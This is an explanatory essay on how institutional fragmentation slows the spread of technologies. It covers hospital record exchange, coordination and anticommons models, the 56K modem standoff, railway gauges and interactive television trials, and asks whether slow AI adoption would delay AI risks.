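# Institutional fragmentation and the spread of new technology: will it slow AI?

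## What is institutional fragmentation, and why might it matter for AI?

Institutional fragmentation means that many organisations, each deciding for itself, control the things a technology needs to work. Legal and business scholars have used similar ideas to explain why some products that perform well on their own never reach most of the people they could serve. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about how fast hospitals, firms and governments will adopt artificial intelligence (AI), and whether slow adoption would also delay the harms that people fear from AI.

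A veterans' hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, offers a small example of fragmentation. Most American clinical data is now electronic, but in early 2024, when an outside emergency department sent a patient to the hospital, the ambulance crew handed over the records on paper. Junior doctors scanned them into the hospital's system at their discretion, usually after the patient had gone home, and pages could get lost in the meantime. In *Enhancing Electronic Availability of Hospital Records Following Interhospital Transfer From Emergency Departments*, Jordano, Fausone and colleagues (2025) found that staff had uploaded an outside record for 13 of the 32 such transfers in January and February, after a median wait of 33 days.

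Clinicians at a large Boston hospital described much the same problems to Garabedian, Kain and colleagues (2025) for *User Requirements and Conceptual Design for an Electronic Data Platform*. Records from outside hospitals arrived as scanned faxes, or occasionally on a disc or USB stick that someone had to load by hand. Getting records was easier when the sending hospital had bought its software from the same vendor, but doctors still complained of "lots of digging". In a talk published by the HBS AI Institute as *Julia Adler-Milstein on the drive for health information interoperability*, Adler-Milstein, of the University of California, San Francisco, said the country had "digitized a fragmented system".

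Two hospitals are not a health system, and the national picture has improved a good deal. According to the US government's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026), the share of hospitals that send, receive, find and integrate outside records electronically rose from 23% in 2014 to 76% in 2025. (The count leaves out federal hospitals, Nashville's among them.)

### The basic terms

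In *The Fragmentation of U.S. Health Care*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge uses "fragmentation" in a stricter sense, to mean that several decision makers make decisions that a single one would have made better. Each may have only some of the relevant information, or have all of it but lack the power to act. Some also gain by shifting costs to others. For instance, a private insurer can skimp on preventive care because Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans, will pay to treat the illness later.

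Elhauge deliberately defines fragmentation as harmful. A neutral definition is better here because it leaves open whether fragmentation does harm, and plenty of separation does none. In Elhauge's own example, hotel guests choose their restaurant but not their housekeeper, and nobody thinks the hotel should also run the airline. Walk-in clinics in shops are a harder case. They may give people quick, cheap care, or care that clashes with what the family doctor is doing, and only evidence about patients can settle which.

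Separation becomes a problem when a technology needs **joint adoption**, meaning that it delivers its main benefit only if several organisations take it up together. A buyer can adopt a better kettle alone. But *The secret to innovation* (Fin24) explains that garages had to retrain staff and buy equipment before they could service the run-flat tyre. They would not do so until enough drivers had the tyre, and too few drivers would have it until garages could service it. Sony had a similar problem with its electronic-book reader in 2006. The device was good, but *What's In It for Them?* (Tuck School of Business) recounts that Sony gave publishers and online distributors no compelling reason to get e-books to buyers.

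Both stories come from the strategy professor Ron Adner's *The Innovator's Blind Spot*, which separates two risks. Co-innovation risk is the danger that other inventions a product depends on will not arrive in time. Adoption chain risk is the danger that partners will not adopt the product, so the final customer never gets to judge it. Adner picked these failures to illustrate the point, so they explain the mechanism well but don't show how often it occurs.

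An **incumbent** is an organisation already established in a market or public service when a new technology arrives, such as a taxi firm when a ride-hailing app launches in its city. A **gatekeeper** controls an asset that others cannot do without, as a landlord does when a tenant needs permission to run a cable through a shared hallway. The taxi firm may oppose the app but have no way to stop passengers from installing it, while the landlord may have no opinion about the cable and still block it by not answering letters. In the Nashville case, the sending hospital is the gatekeeper because only it has the record of what happened in its emergency department.

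A **bypass** is a route to users that does not need the gatekeeper's consent. Patients in Britain's public health service can act as one. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, a focus-group study, patients described taking their care plans from hospital to family doctor and relying on paper letters and medication lists because the computer systems did not connect. One worried about what would happen if they lost track. The example also shows that fragmentation can exist inside a single public service with one name and one source of funding.

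Those patients lacked **interoperability**, which *Benefits and problems of electronic information exchange* defines as "the ability to exchange and use information". E-mail is interoperable because a message sent from one company's service can be opened in another's. Connecting two systems does not guarantee that the information can be used. Health workers interviewed for that study knew of connected systems that filed incoming data in the wrong place or dropped it, so a doctor looking at the screen could not tell whether anything was missing.

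### From invention to deep use

A technology can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Invention is the making of something new. First use is when someone outside the laboratory puts it to work, and economists conventionally reserve the word "innovation" for this (Hall 2003). Diffusion is the spread from those first users through an economy, which may end in wide use. Depth of use is how much of an adopter's work depends on the technology. Hall and Khan (2003) write in *Adoption of New Technology* that invention often looks like a single event, whereas diffusion is slow and continuous, and that diffusion rather than invention sets the pace of economic growth.

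A technology can pass one stage and stall at the next because different people decide at each. A laboratory can invent something on its own, and first use requires only one willing customer. A trial is usually first use under the best conditions, with the inventor's staff there to help and difficult partners either signed up or left out. Wide use depends on thousands of buyers who were not chosen for their enthusiasm. Deep use requires those buyers, and sometimes their suppliers and neighbours, to reorganise their work.

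American hospitals illustrate the last step. *Hospital interoperability by the numbers*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in 2023, 71% of hospitals routinely had outside clinical information available at the point of care, and 42% of clinicians used it. ONC, the federal office that tracks this, began to examine routine exchange separately after 70% of hospitals reported exchanging records at least sometimes, because that measure was too loose to be very informative.

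Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, had a similar gap early on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, while it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers are old by the standards of AI, but they show how a technology can have many users and still account for a small share of work.

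A technology that stalls may also improve less. People learn about a technology by using it in new settings, and Hall points out that this learning leads to improvements in the original. A product stuck at its first use misses much of that feedback.

AI in hospitals already shows this division. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a paper on health AI, separates tools that help one clinician with one task from AI meant to reorganise care across a whole system. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes, can be the first kind, because a doctor can adopt it alone and benefit immediately. The system-wide savings come only after enough doctors have changed how they work, and each doctor may doubt that the organisation will share the gains. The problem can therefore arise among colleagues in one health service, even when no separate companies are involved.

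### Other reasons a technology spreads slowly

New technology normally spreads slowly, so slow spread does not prove fragmentation. Atkin et al. (2014) cite Grübler's 1991 study of 265 cases of diffusion in the United States, most of which took between 15 and 30 years. Anyone who blames fragmentation for a particular failure has to rule out at least four other explanations.

High cost can slow the spread of a technology even where institutions are not fragmented. American farmers took up the tractor slowly, and for a long time economists could not explain why. Stokey (2018) reports that later work explained the pace well by cost and profitability, and that much the same factors account for how fast 12 industrial innovations spread. A farmer needs no one else's agreement to buy a tractor, so fragmentation did not cause the delay, although someone looking for it could easily have blamed it.

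**Weak demand.** Hall and Khan describe diffusion as the sum of many individual decisions, each comparing uncertain benefits with uncertain costs. People may not want a new technology very much. Sony's reader may be an example, since plenty of people in 2006 were presumably content with paper. We could settle this by checking whether they bought e-readers once e-books became easy to get.

A technology can also spread slowly because it is immature. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a big vendor of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to refuse such a tool. Immaturity can be hard to distinguish from fragmentation, however. Philips invested heavily in high-definition television in the mid-1980s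 and ended up with a $2.5 billion write-down because the cameras and transmission standards that the sets needed did not arrive in time. Adner classifies this as co-innovation risk, but it could also be described as an unfinished technology whose missing parts had to come from others.

**A firm needs time to reorganise itself** around a new technology, which is largely why factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. In a survey that PYMNTS reported in *Executives Blame Internal Chaos for Enterprise AI Gaps*, 48% of executives named governance, risk and approval processes as limits on AI at their firms, and 46% named unclear ownership. The consultancy Deloitte found in January 2026 that 30% of organisations were redesigning key processes around AI. These obstacles all lie inside the firm, so a company that didn't have to deal with partners, regulators or incumbents would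 still face them.

Real cases mix these causes. In Nashville the hospital removed most of the delay by itself. Its transfer coordinators began asking for the records before the patient set out, and the median wait fell from 33 days to zero, so the delay came mainly from one organisation's habits. But even then staff uploaded a record for only 51% of transfers. Jordano and colleagues attribute the missing records partly to the hospital's own choices, since it made the request optional and left nights uncovered, and partly to the sending hospitals, which differ in their ability to collect and transmit records. Only the differences between sending hospitals are fragmentation in the strict sense, and the figures don't show how much they contributed.

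Comparing places where one owner controls all the pieces with places where many do is a better test than looking at one failure. If fragmentation is the cause, the same technology at about the same price should spread in the first and stall in the second. Elhauge reports a similar pattern from before most hospitals had gone digital, when electronic records were in general use only in integrated systems such as Kaiser, which combines insurer and provider, and the Veterans Administration. Nashville's hospital belongs to the Veterans Administration, and its trouble with records began where that system ends. The comparison is only suggestive, because those integrated systems also worked within fixed budgets, which gave them a stronger reason to avoid repeated tests. Costs and benefits could therefore also explain the difference.

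### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument that leads from hospital records to the dangers of AI has three steps:

1. Fragmentation has stopped, or long delayed, technologies that worked and that people would have used.
2. AI faces the same barriers.
3. Slower adoption of AI would delay its dangers.

Someone who hopes that clumsy institutions will give the world more time needs all three claims to be true. The first is false if cost, weak demand, immature technology or internal reorganisation explains the historical cases. The second can be false even if the first is true, because a person can start using AI through a browser without a gatekeeper's approval. It may also be true of some sectors and false of others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, puts the spread of AI coding assistants among software developers at one to four years from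 release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration and training.

Opinion on the second claim splits roughly in two. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly their effects appear. Many heads of AI companies instead expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to remove these bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption.

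The third claim needs two more definitions, and it can fail even if everyone agrees about the other two. **Transformative AI** is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky in 2016. A **risk timeline** is an estimate of when AI could first cause a given kind of severe harm. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, slow adoption delays it almost by definition, but slow adoption does not necessarily change a given risk timeline. AI would cause mass unemployment only if a great many employers used it, whereas an attack on a power grid might require just one capable model and one person with bad intentions.

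Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three dates: when an AI system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use that capability widely; and when society measurably changes. These dates can be far apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. Part of that gap is due to how the questions were worded, and forecasters have since moved many of their dates earlier.

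A dangerous capability can matter at the first date, before wide deployment. Some of the people Sarma and colleagues describe worry most about fast progress in the laboratory combined with slow adoption outside it, because outsiders would see little of what the systems could do. In that case the first two claims would be true and the third false. Hospitals would be waiting for the benefits of AI, but the risk timeline would not change.

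## How can separate organisations block a change they would all gain from?

Separate organisations can each make sensible decisions that together stop a technology that works. Economists and legal scholars have described several ways this can happen. Each organisation may wait for the others to move. Several owners may each charge for a part of the whole, making the total too expensive for most users. A project may need so many approvals that one of them fails or comes very late. Or an organisation that stands to lose may control something the change needs. The examples below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so they show how each mechanism works but not how large its effects are in real industries.

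### Waiting for the others

Many products, such as the telephone, become more useful to each user as more people use them. Economists call this a **network effect**. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models consumers who decide what to buy by guessing how large each network will become. Organisations that share an old technology have to make the same guess when they consider leaving it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied that decision in 1985. Their term **excess inertia** describes a group that stays with an old technology although all its members would be better off switching together.

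Suppose a group of hospitals shares records by fax and could move to a new electronic system. If all of them switch, each gets a payoff of 2. A hospital that switches while any other stays with fax gets 0, because it has paid for a system it can't properly use. A hospital that stays with fax gets 1 as long as at least one other stays too. If it is the only one still using fax, it gets 0.5.

Two outcomes are stable. If every hospital has switched, none wants to go back to fax, because a hospital that did so alone would drop from 2 to 0.5. If none has switched, none wants to go first, because it would drop from 1 to 0. All the hospitals prefer the first outcome, but in the second, each is better off keeping fax as long as the others do.

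An organisation's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to all the others switching. Switching brings 2 if they all switch and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 2*p* on average. Staying brings 0.5 if they all switch and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 1 − 0.5*p* on average. Switching is therefore better when *p* is above 0.4.

A 40% chance is not much to require of a single partner. But with ten partners who decide independently, *p* is one hospital's probability of switching raised to the tenth power, so each must be about 91% likely to switch. If a hospital thinks each of the others is 80% likely to switch, the chance that all ten do is only 11%, and it should keep its fax machine. Eleven hospitals that think this of one another could therefore all keep their fax machines, even if they are all fairly keen on the new system.

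This result can fail when organisations decide in turn and know what the others want. In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber (2008) recounts Farrell and Saloner's finding that, under these conditions, everyone switches if everyone prefers the new technology. The last hospital to decide, seeing that all the others have switched, gets 2 by switching and 0.5 by staying, so it switches too. The hospital before it can foresee this, and so can each earlier one, back to the first. Inertia returns when the organisations are unsure how much the others want the change. Talking to one another then removes it if they agree about which technology is better, but makes it worse if they disagree.

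### Too many owners

A group can also waste a technology when everyone knows exactly what everyone else will do. Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, worked this out in 1838 with the example of brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. If one firm has a monopoly of copper and another has a monopoly of zinc, each raises its price, ignoring the sales the other loses as a result. Brass then costs more than it would if a single firm had both monopolies.

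The same thing can happen with permissions. Suppose a service needs the consent of *N* owners and each sets its own fee. The price *P* is the sum of the fees, and the amount of use *Q* is 1 − *P*, so everyone uses the service when it is free and nobody does when the price reaches 1. An owner earns its fee multiplied by *Q*. If it raises the fee by a penny, it collects an extra penny on each remaining unit of use but loses the whole fee on the units that the increase deters. The two effects balance when the fee equals *Q*. Since every owner then charges *Q*, *Q* = 1 − *NQ*, and both the fee and the amount of use are 1/(*N* + 1).

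| Owners | Fee each | Total price | Use of the service | Income of all owners together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Nine owners each charge a fifth of what a single owner would, but their combined charges drive away 80% of the business the single owner would have. The nine owners also lose, because each earns 0.01, while an equal share of the single owner's income would be almost three times as much.

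The legal scholar Michael Heller named this problem the **anticommons**. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, used the standard example of shops in Moscow that stood empty because too many people held rights to keep others out. Combining such rights into one usable bundle can be "brutal and slow". Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, set out the algebra and compared the anticommons with the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people are allowed to graze a pasture and ruin it. The paper suggested that the anticommons helps to explain waste in modern regulatory bureaucracy. The comparison with bureaucracy seems fair up to a point. An office that demands forms and studies raises the cost of a project, as a fee does, but it earns nothing by demanding more, so the formula for the fee doesn't apply.

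The Moscow example, Heller's best-known illustration of the arithmetic, may also be wrong, though the arithmetic does not depend on it. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, blames scarce credit, taxes, corruption and organised crime for the number of traders who sold from kiosks. All of these discouraged large premises, and a kiosk took much less money to open than a shop.

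### A long list of approvals

A project can fail even when nobody charges a fee or waits to see what others do. Suppose ten bodies must all agree, and each is 90% likely to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about two projects in three would fail even though each body rarely refuses.

Real approvals are not fully independent, and if the ten bodies look at the same evidence and tend to reach the same verdict, the chance that all ten approve rises towards 90%. Refusals are not always final either. If each body that refused reconsidered once, with the same 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree about 90% of the time. A long list of approvals therefore probably delays projects more often than it stops them.

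The delay can be long. Suppose each body takes a year on average to answer, and is equally likely to answer in any given week, however long the applicant has already waited (an exponential waiting time). If the applicant writes to all ten on the same day, the first answer arrives after a tenth of a year on average, the second a ninth of a year later, the third an eighth of a year after that, and so on until the last, which takes a further full year. The total averages 2.9 years. If the rules require the applicant to finish with one body before approaching the next, the average is ten years.

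Cutting the list from ten bodies to five raises the chance of success from 35% to 59%, but it only shortens the average wait from 2.9 years to 2.3, because about half of the delay comes from waiting for the last two answers. Setting a deadline for the slowest bodies might therefore save more time than abolishing a few of the quick ones.

Measurements are scarce. *Coordination vs. Differentiation in a Standards War* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2004) cites an estimate by Farrell that formal standards bodies take five years on average to deliver a standard. Some of that time presumably goes on engineering rather than on waiting for members to agree.

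### Incumbents with something to lose

A change that is worth making overall would often leave somebody worse off. If the loser is an incumbent whose consent is needed, it can refuse. For instance, the company with the largest messaging network may decline to connect with smaller ones because its size attracts customers.

Augereau and colleagues cite a 1997 press report that Motorola had earlier prevented a new modem standard by demanding high licence fees for a technology it had patented. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company in Motorola's position wants to stop the standard or has just asked for too much money. The standard is blocked either way, but a lower fee would solve the problem only in the second case.

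Suppose an incumbent can veto a change that would cost it 3 and be worth 10 to everyone else. Paying the incumbent any amount between 3 and 10 would leave all sides better off, so the veto stops the change only if nobody makes the payment. This can happen because the people who would gain are too numerous to raise the money together, because the law forbids the payment, or because the incumbent suspects that the money will stop once it has given up its veto.

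### The 56K modem stand-off

In 1997 many Americans reached the internet through a modem, which sent data over a telephone line to an internet provider. The fastest modems carried about 33 kilobits a second until that February, when two rival designs came out that could carry up to 56: X2, from US Robotics, and K56Flex, from a group led by Rockwell Semiconductor. They worked equally well, but customers got only the old speed if their provider used the other design. The industry expected the market to settle on one design, but a year later it had not.

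Augereau and colleagues used two directories to establish where each of 2,233 internet providers operated and which design it had adopted by July and by October 1997. They then sorted the providers into 2,298 local calling areas. Customers nearly always chose a provider they could reach with a local call, so each area was roughly a separate market. The researchers could therefore compare many local contests, whereas most studies of this kind have only one national contest.

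Providers in each area were split more evenly between the two designs than they would have been if each had chosen at random in proportion to the national shares. If they had mainly wanted to match one another, each area should have tipped towards one design. The researchers measured the split with a "dartboard" index, which is zero for random choices, positive if firms cluster and negative if they spread out. Across 1,595 areas it averaged −0.085, about seven standard errors below zero.

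The order of events also supports this. K56Flex led in 152 areas in July. Over the next three months, X2 gained more new providers than K56Flex in 67 of those areas, and K56Flex gained more in only 20.

An even split could have other causes, such as differences in local demand, so the researchers also built a statistical model. It accounted for each provider's size and equipment, the local population, and rivals' influence on one another's choices. In the model, providers were less likely to adopt a design when more of their competitors had adopted it. When the number of competitors using K56Flex doubled, a provider's probability of choosing it fell by 4.3 percentage points, or about 14%. The evidence for X2 alone is weaker, because the effect was too small to distinguish from zero once the researchers corrected for rivals' mutual influence.

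Providers apparently wanted to avoid competing directly with each other. They gained something from matching their rivals, but more from being different. By October about half of them had adopted a 56K design, but none of the largest had. Twenty firms served more than three quarters of all users. Sales of the new modems were disappointing.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations body, ended the stand-off in February 1998 by announcing V.90, a standard that combined elements of both designs. The ITU could not impose V.90, but the announcement gave everyone a single design to converge on, and sales were strong from then on.

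Augereau and colleagues call the link between the local splits and the national delay speculative. They think customers held back until one design was clearly winning. Providers knew this and earned better margins on whichever design had fewer sellers, so neither design pulled ahead and customers kept waiting. The strongest rival explanation is that everyone was waiting for the ITU, which had been discussing 56K modems since November 1996. The researchers doubt this because the two camps were offering deep discounts to win customers.

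That reply isn't conclusive, because the two camps may have been competing for position inside the ITU. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, report that both expected to adopt an ITU standard eventually, and that X2's early success helped US Robotics get its patented technology into V.90. Either way, the stand-off delayed the technology by about a year but did not stop it.

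### Why markets fail to settle on one standard

Real markets often keep several incompatible designs for years, although economic models with network effects usually end with one winner. Simcoe and Watson explain this with a simple game between two firms, each with a favourite technology. A firm gets a private benefit *b* from using its favourite, perhaps because it owns the patents, and a further benefit *c* if both firms use the same technology.

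*Forking* occurs when one firm wants compatibility and the other would be worse off with it, so *c* is negative for the second firm. The first firm keeps trying to connect, and the second keeps changing its product to prevent it. Microsoft did this in the 1990s with Java, a programming language designed to work on any computer. Software that ran anywhere threatened the Windows operating system, so Microsoft added features to its own version of Java that worked only on Windows.

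Simcoe and Watson use *fragmentation* in a narrower sense than institutional fragmentation, for a situation in which every firm wants a common standard but each wants it to be its own. Suppose a firm earns 2 if it adopts its rival's technology and 1 if both firms hold out. If both gamble on the other giving way, each holds out three quarters of the time and earns an average of 1.5, so even the firm that gives way in an agreement does better than it would on average by gambling. As the payoff when both hold out approaches the payoff from giving way, the chance of agreement falls towards zero. Simcoe and Watson put the modem makers in this situation because each had sunk money and patents into its own design.

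*Splintering* can result from many firms making their own choices, without any manoeuvring. A 2016 version of *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*, which Google funded, gives an example in which three firms each prefer a different standard. A firm earns $2 for every firm that uses its chosen standard, itself included, plus $3 if that standard is its favourite. If each uses its favourite, each earns $5, and a firm that switches alone to another's standard earns $4. If all three used the same standard, the firm that prefers it would earn $9 and the other two $6 each.

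One firm can break this deadlock by committing publicly to its favourite, because the other two would then prefer $6 to $5. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, call this a simple form of market leadership and contrast it with a committee, where the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice. The ITU is a committee in this sense.

In the 1860s, American railways used at least 23 different track widths, and in the 1880s the South still had its own. In May and June 1886, a cartel of southern freight carriers organised the conversion of about 13,000 miles of southern track to match the North. Lines deep in the South had little to gain because they seldom sent goods across the boundary with the North, but they agreed once the cartel had convinced them that all their neighbours were changing too.

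In effect, the cartel charged for this service. Simcoe and Watson report that Gross (2016) found traffic moved from steamships to rail after the switch, but freight prices hardly changed because the cartel held them up. Gross estimated that prices would have fallen by about 10% in a competitive market. But competing railways might not have managed the switch at all.

Simcoe and Watson chose these cases to illustrate their categories, and they point out that we can't infer from them how often markets fail in each way.

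### Doctors who adopt a tool halfway

In a more comfortable form of excess inertia, everyone adopts a technology but hardly anyone changes how they work. In *The partial adoption trap*, the 2026 paper on health AI, doctors whose hospital introduces an AI tool can reject it, use it to save time on their own tasks, or reorganise their work around it.

Suppose a doctor who uses an AI scribe for their own notes gains 3 and loses 1 to the effort of learning it, for a net gain of 2. Reorganising their work around the tool brings a private benefit of 2 but loses 5 to disruption, so a doctor who does it alone ends up at −3. Once enough colleagues have also reorganised, each of them also receives a share of the system-wide gain worth 8 and ends up at 5. No doctor therefore gains by reorganising alone when everyone uses the scribe only for their own notes, or by going back once everyone has reorganised.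 A survey of usage would not distinguish a hospital in the first situation from one in the second, because every doctor in both uses the tool.

The disruption comes mostly from other people. A doctor can learn to use a scribe in a few sessions, but the booking system and the administrative staff still follow the old timetable, however much the doctor practises. In the model, disruption therefore stays high until enough colleagues have reorganised, then falls and does not rise again. A trial that reaches that point and then collapses can make the next attempt easier, unless the collapse also destroys trust.

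Trust matters because management decides how to divide the gains after they have arrived, and larger gains are more tempting to keep. Suppose the doctors above expect to receive only 4 of the 8 that management promised. Reorganising would then leave them with 1 even if everyone did it, which is less than the 2 they already have, so the outcome in which everyone reorganises is no longer stable. The paper therefore mainly recommends that management fix the doctors' share in a contract before the tool arrives, and introduce the tool to whole teams at once so that nobody has to go first.

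The paper is theoretical and does not estimate the threshold or the costs from hospital data. It starts from the observation that system-wide tools stall while single-task tools spread, but does not test it. It also assumes that doctors who keep their old routines receive none of the system-wide gain, although in a real hospital a better booking system would probably help them too. If it did, each doctor could wait for colleagues to make the difficult changes, and the trap would be harder to escape than in the model.

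### Can organisations bargain their way out?

Most of these failures would disappear if the parties made a deal, and Daniel Spulber, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued that they usually will make one. In a small group, organisations that would gain from a shared technology often already know one another. They can easily see whether the others have kept their word, and none has a reason to cheat once everyone has moved. In a large group, the firm that owns the technology has an incentive to bring users together through pricing and advertising. Spulber concludes that markets rarely get stuck with an inferior technology, and that firms connect their systems when doing so is efficient.

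The hospitals with fax machines could sign a contract that takes effect only when all eleven have signed. A hospital that signs gets 2 if the other ten also sign and keeps its 1 if any of them doesn't, so it can't lose by signing. Even without goodwill between them, the hospitals would need only a lawyer and a list of the parties.

Spulber also has an answer to the anticommons. Cournot's owners each post a fee that buyers can take or leave. In the model in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber, 2016), each owner instead makes a binding offer of how much it will supply, then negotiates its price with each buyer. Because a buyer needs every part, the smallest offer limits how much every owner can sell. The owner with the smallest offer therefore does best to set it at the quantity that yields the largest joint profit, and if someone else's offer is smaller, its own makes no difference.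 The result is the output that a single owner would choose, which in the example with nine owners is 0.5 instead of 0.1. *Patent Licensing and Bargaining with Innovative Complements and Substitutes* (Spulber, 2016) extends the argument to patents and explicitly to the anticommons.

Qualcomm, which earns a great deal from licensing patents, helped to fund the work on complementary monopolies. That doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it is a reason to examine the assumptions closely. The model assumes that offers are binding and that negotiating costs nothing, however many parties take part.

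The larger difficulty is that many gatekeepers are not allowed to sell their consent. A town council can't lawfully take money for a building permit, and a medicines regulator can't accept a share of a company's profits. Spulber's argument therefore works best for a few private firms that can enforce contracts with each other. It works less well where a promise must still hold after a change of management, as in the hospital model, or where parties can gain by hiding how much they want the change.

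The modem case offers some support for both views. A handful of firms reached a deal within about a year, and the main bargaining chip was whose patents would go into the standard. But they reached it inside the ITU, after failing to settle the matter in the market.

### When separate organisations help

When one organisation can use a technology alone, having more organisations makes it more likely that at least one will try it. Suppose ten independent firms each have only a 10% chance of trying a new machine. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them tries it, compared with 10% for a monopolist with the same doubts. Once one firm has succeeded, the others can copy it, and they may lose customers if they don't.

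Augereau and colleagues cite David Genesove's (1999) finding that American newspapers in more competitive markets adopted offset printing earlier. A newspaper can buy a press without its rivals' agreement. Competition doesn't always speed up adoption, though. Augereau and colleagues also cite a study which found that ski resorts were less likely to install better lifts when a local competitor had already done so.

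Outsiders may also improve what an owner has neglected. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, developed the Unix operating system in the early 1970s and then licensed it cheaply with no promise of support. In Simcoe and Watson's account, university programmers, including a graduate student named Bill Joy, kept developing it when AT&T had all but abandoned it. Their version was incompatible with AT&T's, and the industry spent years trying to reconcile the two, but Unix might have developed much less without their work.

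A single owner can order a change, so it avoids the problems of waiting and stacked fees. It can also refuse a change, and then there may be no other supplier to turn to. AT&T kept independent manufacturers' devices off its telephone network until 1968, when the US communications regulator forced it to allow them.

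## Why did interactive television fail to reach scale?

In the early 1990s, American cable and telephone companies promised two-way television that would let viewers order any film at any hour, shop, bank, play games against their neighbours and choose among 500 channels. The two most prominent trials were over by the end of 1997. The companies' later joint projects also disappointed, although films on demand eventually became available in homes.

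Interactive television needed several things that different companies held. Cable operators had cables with enough capacity for video, but had laid them out to send the same channels to everybody. Telephone companies could connect any home to any other, but mostly over low-capacity copper wires. Film studios held the rights to the films. Somebody also had to supply each home with a set-top box to decode the signal, and bill customers for each order. An account from early 1995 on The WELL, an online community, describes Disney and three regional telephone companies still working on a 300-page contract months after they had announced a joint venture. Rich Frank, a Disney executive, complained of writing agreements about "a business that isn't there yet, while the government is changing the rules".

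All this looks like a textbook case of fragmentation, but the most famous failure happened inside a single company.

### Time Warner in Orlando

Time Warner owned a film studio, the HBO channel, magazines and one of the largest American cable operators. In January 1993 its head, Gerald Levin, announced the Full Service Network, which the company built in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida. It launched eight months late, on 14 December 1994, with a demonstration to journalists in a hotel ballroom. Next TV's *Orlando Revisited* recounts that the engineers had a backup demonstration ready in case the network crashed, but they didn't need it. Levin ordered a film, paused it, bought a cap from a virtual shop, and returned to the film where he had left it.

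Time Warner's engineers had to create nearly every part of the network themselves. Each home's terminal combined a cable converter with a powerful computer workstation and cost about $4,500. According to *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* (Kim, 1999), only 62 homes had the service in June 1995, and it reached the planned 4,000 around the middle of 1996. Time Warner announced in April 1997 that it would close the network. It never disclosed the total cost, but anonymous sources put it at $300 million to $500 million. That is $75,000 to $125,000 per home, though much of the money presumably paid for research.

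Time Warner owned most of what the network needed or paid suppliers for it, and it didn't need any rival operator's agreement. The network's failure to spread therefore points to cost or weak demand. Bell Atlantic, a regional telephone company, collected better evidence about demand.

### Bell Atlantic and Deutsche Telekom

From May 1995 to October 1996, Bell Atlantic sold films on demand over ordinary telephone lines to nearly 1,000 homes in Virginia. Bell Atlantic (1996) reported that the average home bought 3.3 videos a month in the first six months, compared with 3.2 rented by a typical household with a video recorder. These customers were probably keener than most, since they came from the 8% who had responded to a mailshot. They were also largely replacing video rentals, so the service competed for money people already spent on films.

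The demand was real, but film sales could not cover the cost of an Orlando terminal. Suppose a home bought 3.3 films a month at an invented price of $4 each. Recovering the terminal's $4,500 cost would take 28 years, even if the studios took nothing. But equipment prices were falling fast. Higham reported in *Public's appetite for digital TV gives taste of interactive future* that Time Warner had ordered a million digital boxes at about $400 each because of the Orlando trial. On the same assumptions, a home's purchases would cover that cost in two and a half years.

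Demand for the other services was weaker. The telephone company GTE offered shopping, games and information, but no films, to about half a million homes in New England. By early 1995 it had 4,000 customers, less than 1% of those homes.

Bell Atlantic faced more gatekeepers than Time Warner did. A 1984 law barred telephone companies from offering cable television in their own regions until a court cleared the way in 1993, and other legal limits kept the Virginia trial to 1,000 homes. The company also had no film studio, and it once tried to buy a public television station in Pittsburgh to supply it with programmes. In October 1996 Bell Atlantic promised a commercial launch in Philadelphia for 1998. Its plans for Dover Township, New Jersey, had included 384 digital channels and interactive functions, but by 1997 the company had cut the system back to ordinary cable television. Kim found that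 the interactive ventures faded away around then without official comment. Legal limits and a lack of programmes may well have slowed Bell Atlantic, but its trial doesn't show by how much, because the company was also still waiting for the fibre network it planned to sell the service on.

In Germany, Deutsche Telekom and the state government of Baden-Württemberg planned to connect up to 4,000 homes around Stuttgart. They cut the number to 2,500, then cancelled the trial without connecting any. Tech Monitor blamed the set-top box, which Alcatel delivered on its final deadline and which apparently could not send signals back from the home. A smaller trial in Berlin had 50 users, according to Schenker's *Interactive Television Keeps Waiting to Click with Viewers*. Even with a state government's backing, the national telephone company couldn't buy a box that worked, so the technology was immature.

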